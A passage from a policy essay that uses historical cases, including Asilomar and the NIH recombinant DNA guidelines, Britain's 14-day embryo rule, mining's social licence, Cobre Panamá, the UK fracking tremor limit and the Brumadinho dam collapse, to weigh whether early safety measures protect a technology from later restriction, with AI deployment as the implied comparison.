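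The scientists agreed that protection should be strictest at the beginning and change as they learned more. They also had a selfish reason to accept limits. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that they feared the federal government would otherwise impose harsher ones.

The pause lasted seven months. In the first section's model, a seven-month delay to an entire technology is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of a severe, permanent restriction from 4% to about 3.6%. The pause affected only some experiments, so a smaller cut would have been enough. The containment rules that followed caused more delay. If the pause and the rules together had delayed the whole field by two years, they would have had to cut the yearly chance to about 2.8% to be worthwhile.

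### How the guidelines became looser

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on guidelines rather than a law, partly because guidelines would be easier to revise. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that the dispute took up a third to a half of his working hours for two years.

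The guidelines were only partly voluntary. Scientists with federal grants could lose their funding if they ignored them, while most companies, which the guidelines did not cover, chose to comply. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, traces how quickly the NIH relaxed them:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | New version eases containment and adds a procedure for further revisions |
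| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with K-12, a strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for other host cells |
| July 1981 | Research with K-12 becomes exempt |
| April 1982 | Further revision, but the guidelines stay compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

The most important reason for this success may be that research never stopped. Scientists continued most experiments under containment, and these produced evidence that the risks were smaller than people had feared. In solar geoengineering, by contrast, opposition has stopped even small experiments.

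The form of the rules also made them easier to relax. The NIH had four levels of containment, so it could move an experiment down a level without declaring it harmless. From 1978, the government published proposed changes in its official journal at least 30 days before a committee discussed them in public. That year's revision also shifted the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025). This weakened regulators' usual incentive to keep a precaution.

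The committee included scientists who wanted looser rules for their own work, which gave it a reason to relax the rules but could also have made doing so look like a favour to insiders. In December 1978 the government added 14 members, six of whom were not biologists. Fredrickson had worried that lay members would not understand the science, but later decided they had helped calm the politics. The committee also refused some of the scientists' requests. In 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee eventually voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory.

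### Did Asilomar prevent a law?

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979. Some would have licensed laboratories, and the harshest would have stopped the research until someone had assessed the risks. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

*Innovation in biosafety oversight* attributes the failure of bills to regulate recombinant DNA partly to the NIH guidelines, which seemed to be working. The National Library of Medicine instead emphasises that Congress was divided, with some members wanting strict penalties and others trusting scientists or preferring to leave the matter to local governments. Both explanations could be true, since a divided legislature can more easily do nothing when some rules already exist. But a 1980 bill requiring companies to report their work also failed,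 even though the guidelines had never covered companies. By then the NIH had begun to relax its rules, so fading fear probably mattered too.

Asilomar may also have helped create the threat of legislation that it is credited with removing. The bills came after leading biologists had told the world that their experiments might be dangerous. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos describes three competing accounts of the meeting: as a model of responsibility, a needless disruption, or a self-serving way to escape outside control.

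The argument that the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA caused needless disruption has grown stronger, because three decades of research produced no new epidemic microbe by accident. The safety guidelines that followed the letter therefore probably prevented few disasters, and if they protected the technology, they did so mainly by reassuring people. But nobody knew this at the time. The public might also have learned of the danger without the letter, and scientists who had kept quiet would then have been much harder to trust.

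### Cambridge writes its own rules

Cambridge, Massachusetts, added its own restrictions to the NIH guidelines. In June 1976 a Boston newspaper reported that Harvard was planning a recombinant DNA laboratory with the second-highest level of containment. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with Harvard for years, held public hearings. The city council then imposed a three-month moratorium while a board of residents, including clerical workers, doctors and neighbourhood leaders, studied the danger. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with some extra restrictions and health monitoring. The council wrote these recommendations into law and banned work that needed the highest level of containment.

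The law slowed some research. Baltimore complained that it prohibited experiments the NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists had to borrow space in other laboratories while theirs was being built. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard scientist who feared delays, went to Britain to do important gene-cloning experiments in a biological warfare laboratory.

*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) examines how companies chose where to build, which is better evidence of whether these limits helped than the state's later success. In 1980 Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, was looking for an American site. One of its executives wrote that Cambridge had stricter rules than other places, but that the fight there was over, while "there is uncertainty in surrounding communities." Biogen helped revive the city's law, which the council had repealed by mistake in 1978. It accepted inspections and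 fees but objected to renewing its permit every year, because the city could then have closed an expensive laboratory at any time.

Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan in early 1981. The city would not issue a permit and seemed ready to consider a ban, so the company dropped the plan. It opened a laboratory in Boston, where it met more opposition, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

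These neighbouring cities make a fairly good comparison, and they suggest that companies in Cambridge avoided a later dispute because the city had argued about the research early. However, the fear in Somerville may have come partly from the scientists' own warnings. An alderman told the company that "if five years ago this was frightening to people of your background", it should consider how people in Somerville felt. The industry could also grow without strict rules. Biogen's advisers wanted to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology regardless of the rules, and Californian companies grew quickly after choosing towns that were lenient or indifferent. Genentech, for example, settled in South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation elsewhere.

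Money also changed minds in Cambridge, which had lost factories and needed taxes and jobs. Before a vote in 1982, Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company to come. That June a Biogen technician poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a sink, and the company's president took samples from the sewers. Biogen still opened its pilot factory the following year. Existing safeguards may have helped the city stay calm, but the prospect of tax revenue helped too.

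As critics of early safeguards would expect, local rules kept spreading after the fear had faded, and ninety communities in the Boston area had them by 2024. But the industry's own association had promoted rules modelled on Cambridge's, because banks and landlords wanted proof that a laboratory had local approval. For these companies, a strict but stable rule was often less costly than the risk that neighbours would object after construction had begun.

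### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In vitro fertilisation gave scientists human embryos to study outside the body, and the moral objections to this research were much deeper than those to modified bacteria. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing research only for the first 14 days. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990 and created a licensing body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA).

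The rule bans growing an embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears if that happens sooner. The streak is a band of cells that marks the beginning of the body's layout. Warnock admitted the exact number was somewhat arbitrary but wanted a limit anyone could check. "Everyone can count up to 14," she said, according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

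Within that two-week limit, British law lets scientists with a licence study human embryos and even "admixed" embryos, which combine human and animal material. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990, by contrast, made it a crime to use an embryo for research at any stage.

Warnock's limit gave British lawmakers who were uneasy about embryo research an alternative to prohibition. But the comparison with Germany doesn't prove that the limit saved British research from a ban, because Germany's history of medical crimes under the Nazis made its politics very different. A German committee that proposed a 14-day limit might have failed.

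The 14-day limit on embryo research also placed an unusually small burden on scientists. Until recently they could not keep embryos alive that long, so for decades the limit prohibited almost nothing they could do. At a discount rate of 5%, a loss that begins 25 years after a decision counts for less than 30% as much as the same loss beginning today. AI developers rarely have the chance to give up something they can't yet do but their critics care about.

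The 14-day limit has begun to restrict research. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages* explains that laboratories destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, although they could keep some alive for longer. Many scientists think studying later embryos would help explain miscarriage and congenital disorders.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its 14-day guideline in May 2021, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021) reports. British law has been slower to change. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, but Parliament would have to amend the law. In February 2026 the Nuffield Council was still preparing to bring together more than 100 members of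 the public to discuss the options, according to its announcement, *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026).

The difference is partly that a scientific society can revise a guideline without asking a legislature. But a law probably reassures people more because scientists can't change it by themselves.

Evidence also plays a smaller part in debates over the embryo limit than it did with recombinant DNA, where experiments could show that a strain of bacteria was harmless. No experiment can settle what moral status an embryo has on its fifteenth day. The HFEA's chief executive acknowledged in a speech that some people oppose all embryo research, while others want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before asking for a longer period. If Parliament moves the limit just when it starts to restrict scientists, people who accepted it as a moral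 boundary may doubt that the next one will last.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology means making and using materials so small that they may behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. Some people in the field worried that the technology would meet the same hostility as genetically modified crops. The US government began funding research on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials in the early 2000s, while the industry was still young.

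The best-known voluntary measure was the Nano Risk Framework, developed by DuPont, a large chemical company, and Environmental Defense, a campaign group. Their leaders co-wrote a 2005 *Wall Street Journal* article, "Let's Get Nanotech Right", according to Goode's *Framing the DuPont/ED Nano Risk Framework*. The partners published a draft framework for public comment in February 2007 and the final version that June. A company that followed it would assess a material's risks before using the material and reassess them when new data arrived.

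DuPont delayed at least one project after applying the framework. It found that it didn't know enough about some of the risks of using tiny iron particles to clean up pollution, and decided to wait for more data before testing, Instrument Business Outlook's *Nanotechnology* reported. Critics still objected that the framework was voluntary.

The feared backlash stayed small, and no general ban followed. But the framework probably reassured few members of the public. People downloaded it just over 3,000 times in its first year (Environmental Defense Fund and DuPont, 2008), which is respectable for a technical document, but most of them were probably specialists. Downloading it also did not commit a company to anything.

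The framework might instead have prevented an accident, and DuPont's iron project shows how this could happen without the public noticing. But a single delayed project is weak evidence that a disaster was avoided. A more likely reason for the calm is that campaigners had little to organise against. Nanotechnology is a way of making many unrelated things, from coatings to electronics, and no company dominated it as Monsanto dominated modified crops. Crediting the framework would require evidence that companies that ignored it met more opposition than DuPont did. Without that evidence, nanotechnology should not count as a success for early safeguards, although the safeguards do not seem to have alarmed anyone either.

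### What Asilomar left out

Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 led historians and scientists to reassess the conference. Many critics accept that the safety rules were reasonable but argue that the scientists defined the problem too narrowly. The organisers chose whom to invite and limited attendance, which they said would encourage frank discussion. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, including 21 from the news media. The programme included a session on ethical and legal concerns, but the decisions were about containment.

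Ownership was the most awkward omission. Stanford University had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. Cobb writes that Berg knew before the meeting and was horrified, because if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich. Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, had signed the letter asking for the pause, and in 1976 he helped found Genentech. Stanford argued that a patent would help it enforce safety. Yi doubts this, because scientists at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

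The meeting did not cover weapons either. An international convention against biological weapons was about to take effect, so the matter seemed settled. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and Cobb reports that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. In 1982 the NIH committee also decided not to add a ban on weapons work to its guidelines, reasoning that the convention already covered it. This was a serious gap, but a government willing to violate a treaty in secret was very unlikely to obey a laboratory guideline.

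The third complaint is that nobody asked the public. Hurlbut argues that when scientists govern themselves, the public may accept it for a while but eventually react with distrust. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises a related editorial by Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of science policy. She thinks Asilomar reinforced the idea that only experts should guide the rules and that physical danger should be their main concern. Scientists were then unprepared when farmers and governments in poorer countries objected to patents on modified crops, and some countries imposed bans.

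The later fight over genetically modified crops supports part of this criticism. Europeans complained about choice, corporate power and who benefited, and showing that the food was safe could not resolve those complaints. American regulators and Monsanto's leaders had thought about risk much as the scientists at Asilomar had.

But it is hard to blame the meeting for European opposition to modified crops twenty years later. If self-regulation by American scientists had bred distrust, we would expect the strongest reaction in the United States, but farmers there planted the crops with little resistance. Patients also accepted insulin from modified bacteria, which came out of the same research and the same rush for patents. Unlabelled soybeans and the mad cow scandal explain the timing in Europe much better.

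A broader meeting might also have failed to agree on anything. In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents, including activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups, met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. Cobb, who took part, describes debates on weapons, AI, synthetic cells, the release of modified organisms and public involvement. The organisers soon saw that participants would not agree on even one position per theme. Participants instead published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only about a tenth of them. They never properly discussed gene drives, and six months later Burkina Faso shut down Target Malaria's work. The comparison with 1975 is imperfect, because the scientists then had a single urgent problem and a pause to end, but it suggests that they reached agreement partly because they left so much out.

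Public deliberation can be limited to specific questions. The Cambridge review board let residents decide, but its members called the philosophical questions about genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge" and asked only whether the research would endanger the city's health. They reached a conclusion in a few months, and companies were still relying on the resulting rules decades later.

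## Mining, oil and gas: the cost of losing local consent

The Genetics Institute could move to another city when Somerville would not approve its laboratory, but a mining company has to work where the ore is. It therefore needs local people to tolerate the mine, usually for decades. If they turn against it after construction, the company can lose a great deal of money. Researchers have tried to measure this loss, and their results help show how much of it safety measures could prevent.

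### A licence nobody issues

A social licence to operate is the continuing acceptance of a project by the people it affects, as distinct from its legal permit. Mining companies usually trace the phrase to Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian company Placer Dome. In 1996, waste from a mine that Placer Dome partly owned flooded a river in the Philippines. According to *The social license to operate* (Thomson, 2019), Cooney told a World Bank meeting in March 1997 that a company needed the support of local communities as well as the government's permission. If communities withheld their support, the project would risk conflict and delay.

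The idea of a social licence came from the mining industry, as Cooney (2017) points out in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*, though opponents of mines now often treat it as an inviolable principle. The phrase is slightly older than the World Bank meeting. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found that a Shell director had used it in a speech in June 1996. That December the deputy chairman of BHP, an Australian mining company, said any company needed a "social licence", and admitted that BHP had failed to listen carefully to people along the Ok Tedi river in Papua New Guinea, where sediment from its mine had built up.

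An even earlier and broader version dates from 1993, when Mark Goyder, who ran a British inquiry into the future of business, wrote that every business gets a "licence to operate" from the community. He argued that the conduct of business as a whole would affect each company's licence, and that companies with better measures could more easily avoid regulation. Goyder told Vanclay that he had heard the idea from a former managing director of BP, who said it was already common in mining and oil.

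Thomson and another consultant, Robert Boutilier, later divided the social licence into levels. At the lowest level, people reject the project. If they think the company is legitimate and follows the rules, they accept the project, which may mean little more than tolerating it. If they also find the company credible and have negotiated formal agreements with it, they approve of the project. At the highest level, they trust the company so much that they feel the project is partly theirs.

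For deployment, the step from rejection to acceptance matters most, because a mine can operate while its neighbours merely tolerate it. The levels above acceptance may matter more after an accident, when people have to decide whether to believe the company's explanation. Tolerance is also hard to recognise from outside, and Vanclay warns that a lack of protest doesn't prove people have accepted a project.

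Critics think the idea of a social licence mainly serves the companies. Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, describe it as the industry's response to opposition and a way to stay viable. They grant that it drew attention to social issues, but argue that it offered no shared plan for development and no way to restore the confidence that communities had lost. In a later chapter, they trace the idea to the industry's realisation that people wanted its products but disliked the industry.

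This criticism matters even to someone who only cares about deployment. A company that sees local consent as a business risk has a reason to spend just enough to prevent a blockade. That may hold off protests for some years without making the mine any safer, and the first serious spill could set them off.

### How a community stops a mine

*Costs of company-community conflict in the extractive sector* (Davis and Franks, 2014) describes how these conflicts commonly escalate. Waste leaks from a mine and damages people's health or livelihoods. The people affected complain, then protest, then block the road. Security guards may respond violently, which makes the conflict worse.

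People can also go to court or vote. In the Indian state of Orissa, the company Vedanta built a $1 billion refinery to process bauxite from a mine it planned nearby. The government withdrew the mine's environmental permits in 2010 after protests, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the mine could go ahead only if the local village councils agreed. *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs* (Franks, Davis and colleagues, 2014) reports that all 12 refused. Vedanta had to find ore elsewhere, and the refinery shut down at times. American towns have recently used local votes against data centres in a similar way.

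The refinery illustrates why delay costs more once a company has spent its money. Suppose a mine costs $4 billion to build and is then worth $6 billion, and the company discounts future money at 10% a year. Before construction, a year's delay postpones a net gain of $2 billion, which costs the company about $180 million. Once it has spent the $4 billion, the same delay postpones the full $6 billion and costs about $545 million. Protesters can therefore threaten the company with a loss three times as large.

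Conflicts are less likely to stop a mine altogether once it is operating. A company with billions at stake will fight harder to keep it, and so will a government that has begun to collect taxes from it. Franks and colleagues found that conflicts were especially likely to end in suspension or abandonment while companies were still studying or building a mine. When conflict arose early, companies tended to withdraw or consider a fundamental redesign. Later, they tended to adjust the design or pay for social programmes, which compensate people for the harm instead of reducing it. Reducing the harm itself is cheapest before construction.

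### What conflict costs

Franks and colleagues estimated the costs from 45 confidential interviews, mostly with people at mining and oil companies, and examined 50 mines with long or serious conflicts. Opponents had blockaded 25 of the mines. People had died in 21 of the conflicts, and 15 had caused projects to be suspended or abandoned.

The interviewees named lost production from delays as the most frequent cost. Several said that a large mine, with a construction budget of $3 billion to $5 billion, could lose about $20 million in present value for each week of delay. The published accounts of a Latin American mine support this figure. A nine-month delay during its construction in 2010 added $750 million to its costs, or about $19 million a week. Smaller stoppages cost much less:

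| What conflict delayed | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Early exploration | About $10,000 a day |
| Advanced exploration, with drilling | Up to $50,000 a day |
| A whole operation, after protests shut a few power lines | $750,000 a day |
| A mine costing $3 billion to $5 billion | About $20 million a week, or nearly $3 million a day |

Companies often don't notice these costs because they don't add them up. One company reviewed about a dozen projects, scaled the results to its largest ones, and concluded that problems such as local conflict, slow permits and politics had cost it more than $6 billion in two years. Another assumed that a mine's manager would spend 5% of their time on such problems, but at one of its subsidiaries, in an unnamed African country, it was actually 10% to 15%.

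These numbers show what serious conflict can cost, not what an average mine should expect to lose. The researchers chose the 50 cases partly because enough information about them was available, which favours the most notorious conflicts. In the interviews, staff who handle community relations also had a reason to remember the most expensive cases, because they wanted figures like these to persuade their managers that the work was valuable.

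A company also needs to know the cost of preventing the conflict. Two copper and gold projects in Peru that met opposition over water give some idea. At Quellaveco, in the south, Anglo American agreed after long talks to take water from other sources and to restore a river it would divert. The redesign raised the project's estimated cost from $3.3 billion to $5 billion. If delay costs $20 million a week, the extra $1.7 billion equals the cost of 85 weeks of delay, so the redesign was worthwhile only if it prevented a longer delay or the mine's cancellation.

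Anglo American opened Quellaveco in 2022. By 2012, the American company Newmont had reported spending $1.5 billion on its Conga project in northern Peru, but protests over four mountain lakes had forced it to suspend construction. It later shelved the mine. Quellaveco's redesign looks like a good investment by comparison. But Newmont had also offered to build extra reservoirs, so a safer plan doesn't always persuade local people.

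In the 50 cases, the people involved most often said they were fighting about environmental matters, especially pollution and access to natural resources such as water. But when the researchers looked at what had first damaged relations, they most often found social and economic problems over who received the benefits, differences in culture, and whether the company consulted people properly. A safeguard against pollution may therefore answer the public complaint without resolving the problems that made people resent the mine.

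### Local support and the price of gold-mining shares

If conflict is so expensive, investors should pay less for a company whose neighbours oppose it. *Spinning Gold* (Henisz, Dorobantu and Nartey, 2014) tested this on 19 companies that owned 26 gold mines between 1993 and 2008. The companies were listed in Toronto, but the mines were outside the United States, Canada and Australia. None owned more than three of the mines, so news about a single mine could noticeably affect its owner's share price.

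Research assistants read press articles about the mines and their owners and recorded more than 50,000 events, such as protests and statements of support. They scored each event from −10 for extreme conflict to +10 for close cooperation. The researchers used the events that involved the company itself, about half of the total, to calculate how good each mine's relations were over the previous two years, giving recent events more weight.

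The researchers then treated a company's market value as the value of its gold, minus extraction costs, multiplied by the chance that it could mine the gold on schedule. A 2011 draft of the study found that investors paid about 28 cents for each dollar of gold, a discount of 72%. The published version reports that the discount fell to between 13% and 37% after the researchers adjusted for the mines' relations with the people and organisations around them. In the draft, similar results also depended on adjusting for how easily each government could change its policies.

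Franks and colleagues cite this study as evidence that two-thirds of these companies' market value depended on how they dealt with such groups. That is a misreading, because part of the fall in the discount is arithmetic. If the researchers had halved the value of every mine's gold, using no information about local support, investors would have seemed to pay 56 cents per dollar of gold instead of 28, and the discount would have shrunk from 72% to 44%.

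Other estimates of the effect are far smaller. In 2012 the bank Credit Suisse estimated that environmental, social and governance risks lowered the value of Australian mining and oil shares by an average of 2.2%. Part of the gap reflects a real difference in risk, since a company with one gold mine in a poor country can lose everything if that mine closes. But the two figures are so far apart that neither is a good guide for a company in another industry.

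Something other than good relations may also explain the higher value. Some mines in remote places with few neighbours, little farming and a friendly government would have good relations and a high value whatever the company did. The draft reports similar results from comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of advantages that never change, such as a remote location. High share prices did not predict better relations later, so the results don't simply reflect successful companies paying for good relations. New discoveries of gold did not make people more hostile either.

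Advantages that change over time are harder to rule out. A new government might favour mining, which would both improve the press coverage and raise the share price. The researchers included government officials among the groups whose actions they recorded, so an official's approval of a mine could count as good relations, although it would raise the share price even if the neighbours hated the mine.

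The results were also similar when the researchers counted only events involving other businesses, such as suppliers, and left out communities and governments. If local consent were driving the results, this exclusion should have weakened them. The scores may therefore partly measure good and bad news about a mine in general. The study is decent evidence that investors care about conflict, but the researchers did not measure what companies spent on safety or on their neighbours, so it can't show that such spending is profitable.

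### Fair treatment as well as less harm

Surveys of people living near mines come closer to explaining why they accept the mines. In *The paths to social licence to operate*, Moffat and Zhang (2014) surveyed people in an Australian mining region more than once. They asked how much the mine had harmed local services and facilities, how pleasant people's dealings with its staff had been, and whether the company had treated them fairly when making decisions. They then estimated how each of these related to trust in the company and acceptance of the mine.

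All three affected acceptance through trust. People who had suffered less harm, or had been treated better, trusted the company more and were more willing to accept its mine. Moffat and Zhang conclude that companies need both to reduce the harm and to treat people fairly and deal with them well.

People may remember a mine's staff as fair because they already like the mine. Surveying people repeatedly helps, because later events can't have caused an earlier opinion, but something else could still have shaped both the earlier and later answers. Australia also has strong courts and regulators, and a polite meeting with the company may count for less where people lack that protection.

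The harm in this survey was also mostly the ordinary strain that a mine puts on a town, rather than a small chance of catastrophe. People can't judge that kind of risk from experience, so they have to rely even more on whether they trust the company.

### Cobre Panamá: a mine closed without a disaster

Cobre Panamá, an open-pit copper mine in the rainforest near Panama's Caribbean coast, supplied about 1.5% of the world's mined copper. It accounted for 75% of Panama's exports and 5% of its economy, according to Teletica's *Panamá negociará con firma canadiense para reactivar cuestionada mina de cobre* (2026).

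In October 2023 Panama's legislature approved a new contract with the local subsidiary of First Quantum, the Canadian company that owned most of the mine. Protesters blocked roads across the country for weeks, and people in small boats blockaded the mine's port, forcing the company to cut production. In November the Supreme Court ruled the contract unconstitutional because it broke environmental and public-tender rules, and the mine closed.

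The mine had not had an accident comparable to a dam collapse. Opponents objected to the clearing of rainforest and feared for the water supply. The fullest official assessment came much later, when the government hired the inspection company SGS to audit the mine. La Prensa's *Cobre Panamá espera decisión del Gobierno sobre el futuro de la mina* (2026) reports that the audit took eight months. It ended in June 2026 with an overall compliance score of 88%, according to Newsroom Panama's *The Cobre Panamá Mine* (2026).

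That score suggests that the company met most of its obligations, but it is hard to interpret because it combines environmental, legal and operational requirements. One serious failure to control pollution would matter more than many missing documents. The audit also came more than two years after the mine closed, too late to reassure anyone who was deciding whether to join the protests.

Safety was only part of the dispute. Newsroom Panama describes protests over both the environment and the terms of the agreement, and many Panamanians felt politicians had given away a national resource on poor terms. The contract also broke the rules on public tenders, which even a perfect environmental record would not have corrected. First Quantum could have strengthened its legal position more by insisting on an open tender, although a rival might then have won the contract.

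Panama is now considering whether to let the mine reopen. In September 2026 a committee of ministers recommended negotiating a restart to pay for the mine's eventual closure without burdening the state (Jamasmie, 2026, *Panama panel backs path to Cobre Panama restart*). At that point the president had not decided, and nobody had set a closing date or chosen a legal model (La Estrella de Panamá, 2026, *‘Abrir para cerrar’*). On 16 November President José Raúl Mulino announced formal talks with First Quantum.

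Mulino wants independent oversight, strict environmental standards, public reports on what the company extracts, and a closure plan that the company pays for and cannot extend. He also wants an end to the company's legal claims against Panama and the largest possible economic benefit for the country. The public will have a say before any agreement. First Quantum has accepted the idea of stronger safeguards and outside supervision, though offering them before 2023 might have cost it less.

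The closure has lasted three years so far. At the 5% discount rate in the first section's model, losing three years of benefits destroys about 14% as much value as a permanent ban would. First Quantum says the halt has cost Panama $3.5 billion, but the company has an interest in a large figure. If the talks succeed, Panama's need for money and jobs will probably have mattered more than the audit, much as the need for electricity helped bring back nuclear power.

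### British shale gas: a limit that stopped the work

Companies extract gas from shale by hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which means pumping water, sand and chemicals into the rock at high pressure to crack it. In spring 2011, fracking by Cuadrilla caused two small earthquakes near Blackpool, in north-west England, the larger of magnitude 2.3. Work stopped while the government reviewed the risk.

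Cuadrilla's consultants suggested that it stop pumping after any tremor of magnitude 1.7 or more. The government's reviewers preferred a limit of 0.5, which ministers adopted when they allowed fracking again in December 2012. People on the surface would not normally feel a tremor that small. Cuadrilla accepted the limit, and ministers suggested that they might raise it as experience grew.

Cuadrilla did not start fracking again until October 2018, at Preston New Road, also near Blackpool. Tremors soon exceeded the limit, and the company had to pause for at least 18 hours each time this happened during pumping. After several pauses, it had fractured only a small part of its first well as planned. Cuadrilla and another company, Ineos, asked for a higher limit. In April 2019 the government's shale gas commissioner, Natascha Engel, resigned, complaining that the rule amounted to a ban.

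The government never raised the limit on tremors. With recombinant DNA, scientists kept working under strict containment, and their results persuaded officials to relax the rules. But the tremor limit kept interrupting the work that might have shown whether a higher limit was safe. It also had no intermediate levels, so officials could not loosen it in steps while keeping a firm upper limit. Monitors published every tremor, so even one that nobody had felt could become a news story about a company breaching its safety limit.

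But the limit also left some risk in place, because a rule about when to stop pumping can't prevent an earthquake that comes after pumping has stopped. On 26 August 2019, days after Cuadrilla had stopped pumping, a tremor of magnitude 2.9 shook houses around Preston New Road. Magnitudes are logarithmic, so the ground moved roughly 250 times as much as it would in a magnitude 0.5 tremor at the same distance. In November the government imposed a moratorium on fracking in England, citing a report by the industry's regulator that nobody could reliably predict how large such tremors would be.

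A higher limit would have let Cuadrilla learn more about the gas and might have shown that the wells were worth developing. It could also have caused a larger earthquake sooner. In terms of the first section's model, the limit greatly delayed deployment and seems to have done little to prevent the later restriction.

Residents worried about water, lorry traffic and the countryside as well as earthquakes, and climate campaigners opposed any new source of fossil fuel. Lancashire's county council had refused permission for Preston New Road in 2015, and a minister in London overruled it the next year. For many residents, the argument was then also about who had the right to decide, which no limit on tremors could settle.

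In September 2022, after gas prices rose sharply, Prime Minister Liz Truss lifted the moratorium on fracking but promised that it would go ahead only with local consent. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium the following month. High prices made the gas more valuable to the country, but people near the wells would still have borne most of the disruption, and the government had not decided how to ask for their consent.

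### Brumadinho: the certificate and the dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam collapsed at an iron-ore mine near Brumadinho, in south-eastern Brazil, and killed 270 people. The dam held back tailings, the waste left after a company extracts the valuable minerals from ore. Its owner, Vale, had raised it by the upstream method, in which each new layer rests partly on waste already behind the dam. This method is cheap, but the dam can fail suddenly if the waste starts to behave like a liquid. The mine's canteen and offices stood below the dam, and most of the dead worked for Vale or its contractors.

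Safety was clearly the central issue at Brumadinho. Vale had hired a German inspection company, TÜV SÜD, which certified the dam as stable only months before it collapsed. Brazilian prosecutors later charged both companies over the collapse, and TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility. In the experiments on AI certificates, participants trusted a label partly because they had no reason to doubt the experts behind it, but after Brumadinho people had good reason to ask who chooses and pays the inspector.

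Another dam in the same state, at a mine that Vale owned jointly with BHP, had failed in 2015 and killed 19 people. The industry responded with new guidance but no detailed global standard. After the second disaster, large investors, led by the Church of England's pension board and the ethics council of Sweden's state pension funds, asked hundreds of mining companies to publish details of their dams. Investors who own shares in many mining companies suffer when one company damages the reputation of them all, so they have a reason to press even the careful ones for better rules.

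The Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management followed in August 2020. It came from a process set up by the United Nations Environment Programme, an investors' association and the International Council on Mining and Metals, which represents many of the largest mining companies. It requires independent reviews, a named executive accountable for each dam, emergency plans, and published information about the risks. It also requires companies to involve the people who live below a dam in decisions that affect them. The council's members promised to meet the standard by August 2023 at their most dangerous dams and by August 2025 at the rest. Other companies don't have to follow it unless a government, lender or investor requires them to.

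The standard therefore came too late to test whether an early safeguard would have protected the industry. Vale's losses suggest how much an early one might have saved. Its iron-ore production fell from about 385 million tonnes in 2018 to 302 million in 2019, as it stopped work at several sites with similar dams. In 2021 it agreed to pay about $7 billion in compensation and repairs. Rebuilding or emptying a dangerous dam in time would have cost far less, although Vale had many dams and would also have had to secure some that might never have failed.

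Brazil banned upstream dams and ordered companies to dismantle the existing ones, but it did not ban iron mining. Panama and England imposed broader restrictions, although far fewer people had been harmed there. Brazil's response was probably narrower because officials could blame a particular kind of dam, and companies already knew other ways to store the waste. In England, officials had no safer method of fracking to require instead, and in Panama the problem was the contract itself. Economic dependence can't fully explain the difference, since Panama closed a mine that supplied most of its exports.

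## How safety requirements slow deployment

Britain's tremor limit repeatedly stopped fracking, but most safety requirements slow a technology more gradually. Companies spend time and money meeting them. Governments add rules after a scare and seldom remove them, so the burden can keep growing even if each rule made sense at the time. Approval also costs a small firm about as much as a large one, which can leave a few big companies with little competition. Economists have studied these effects for decades in nuclear power and medicines, where it is hard to separate the delay caused by safety requirements from delay with other causes.

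### Why American reactors became expensive

In the 1960s, American utilities could finish a reactor in 40 to 60 months. By the late 1970s, reactors of the same types routinely took 150 to 200 months, according to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* Delay raises costs because utilities borrow to pay for construction. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. If the construction work had cost the same, that change would still have raised the total by 86%. Interest rates also rose in those years, so slow building caused only part of the increase.

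Across 107 American reactors, the cost of construction work per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design usually didn't lower the cost either. For three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

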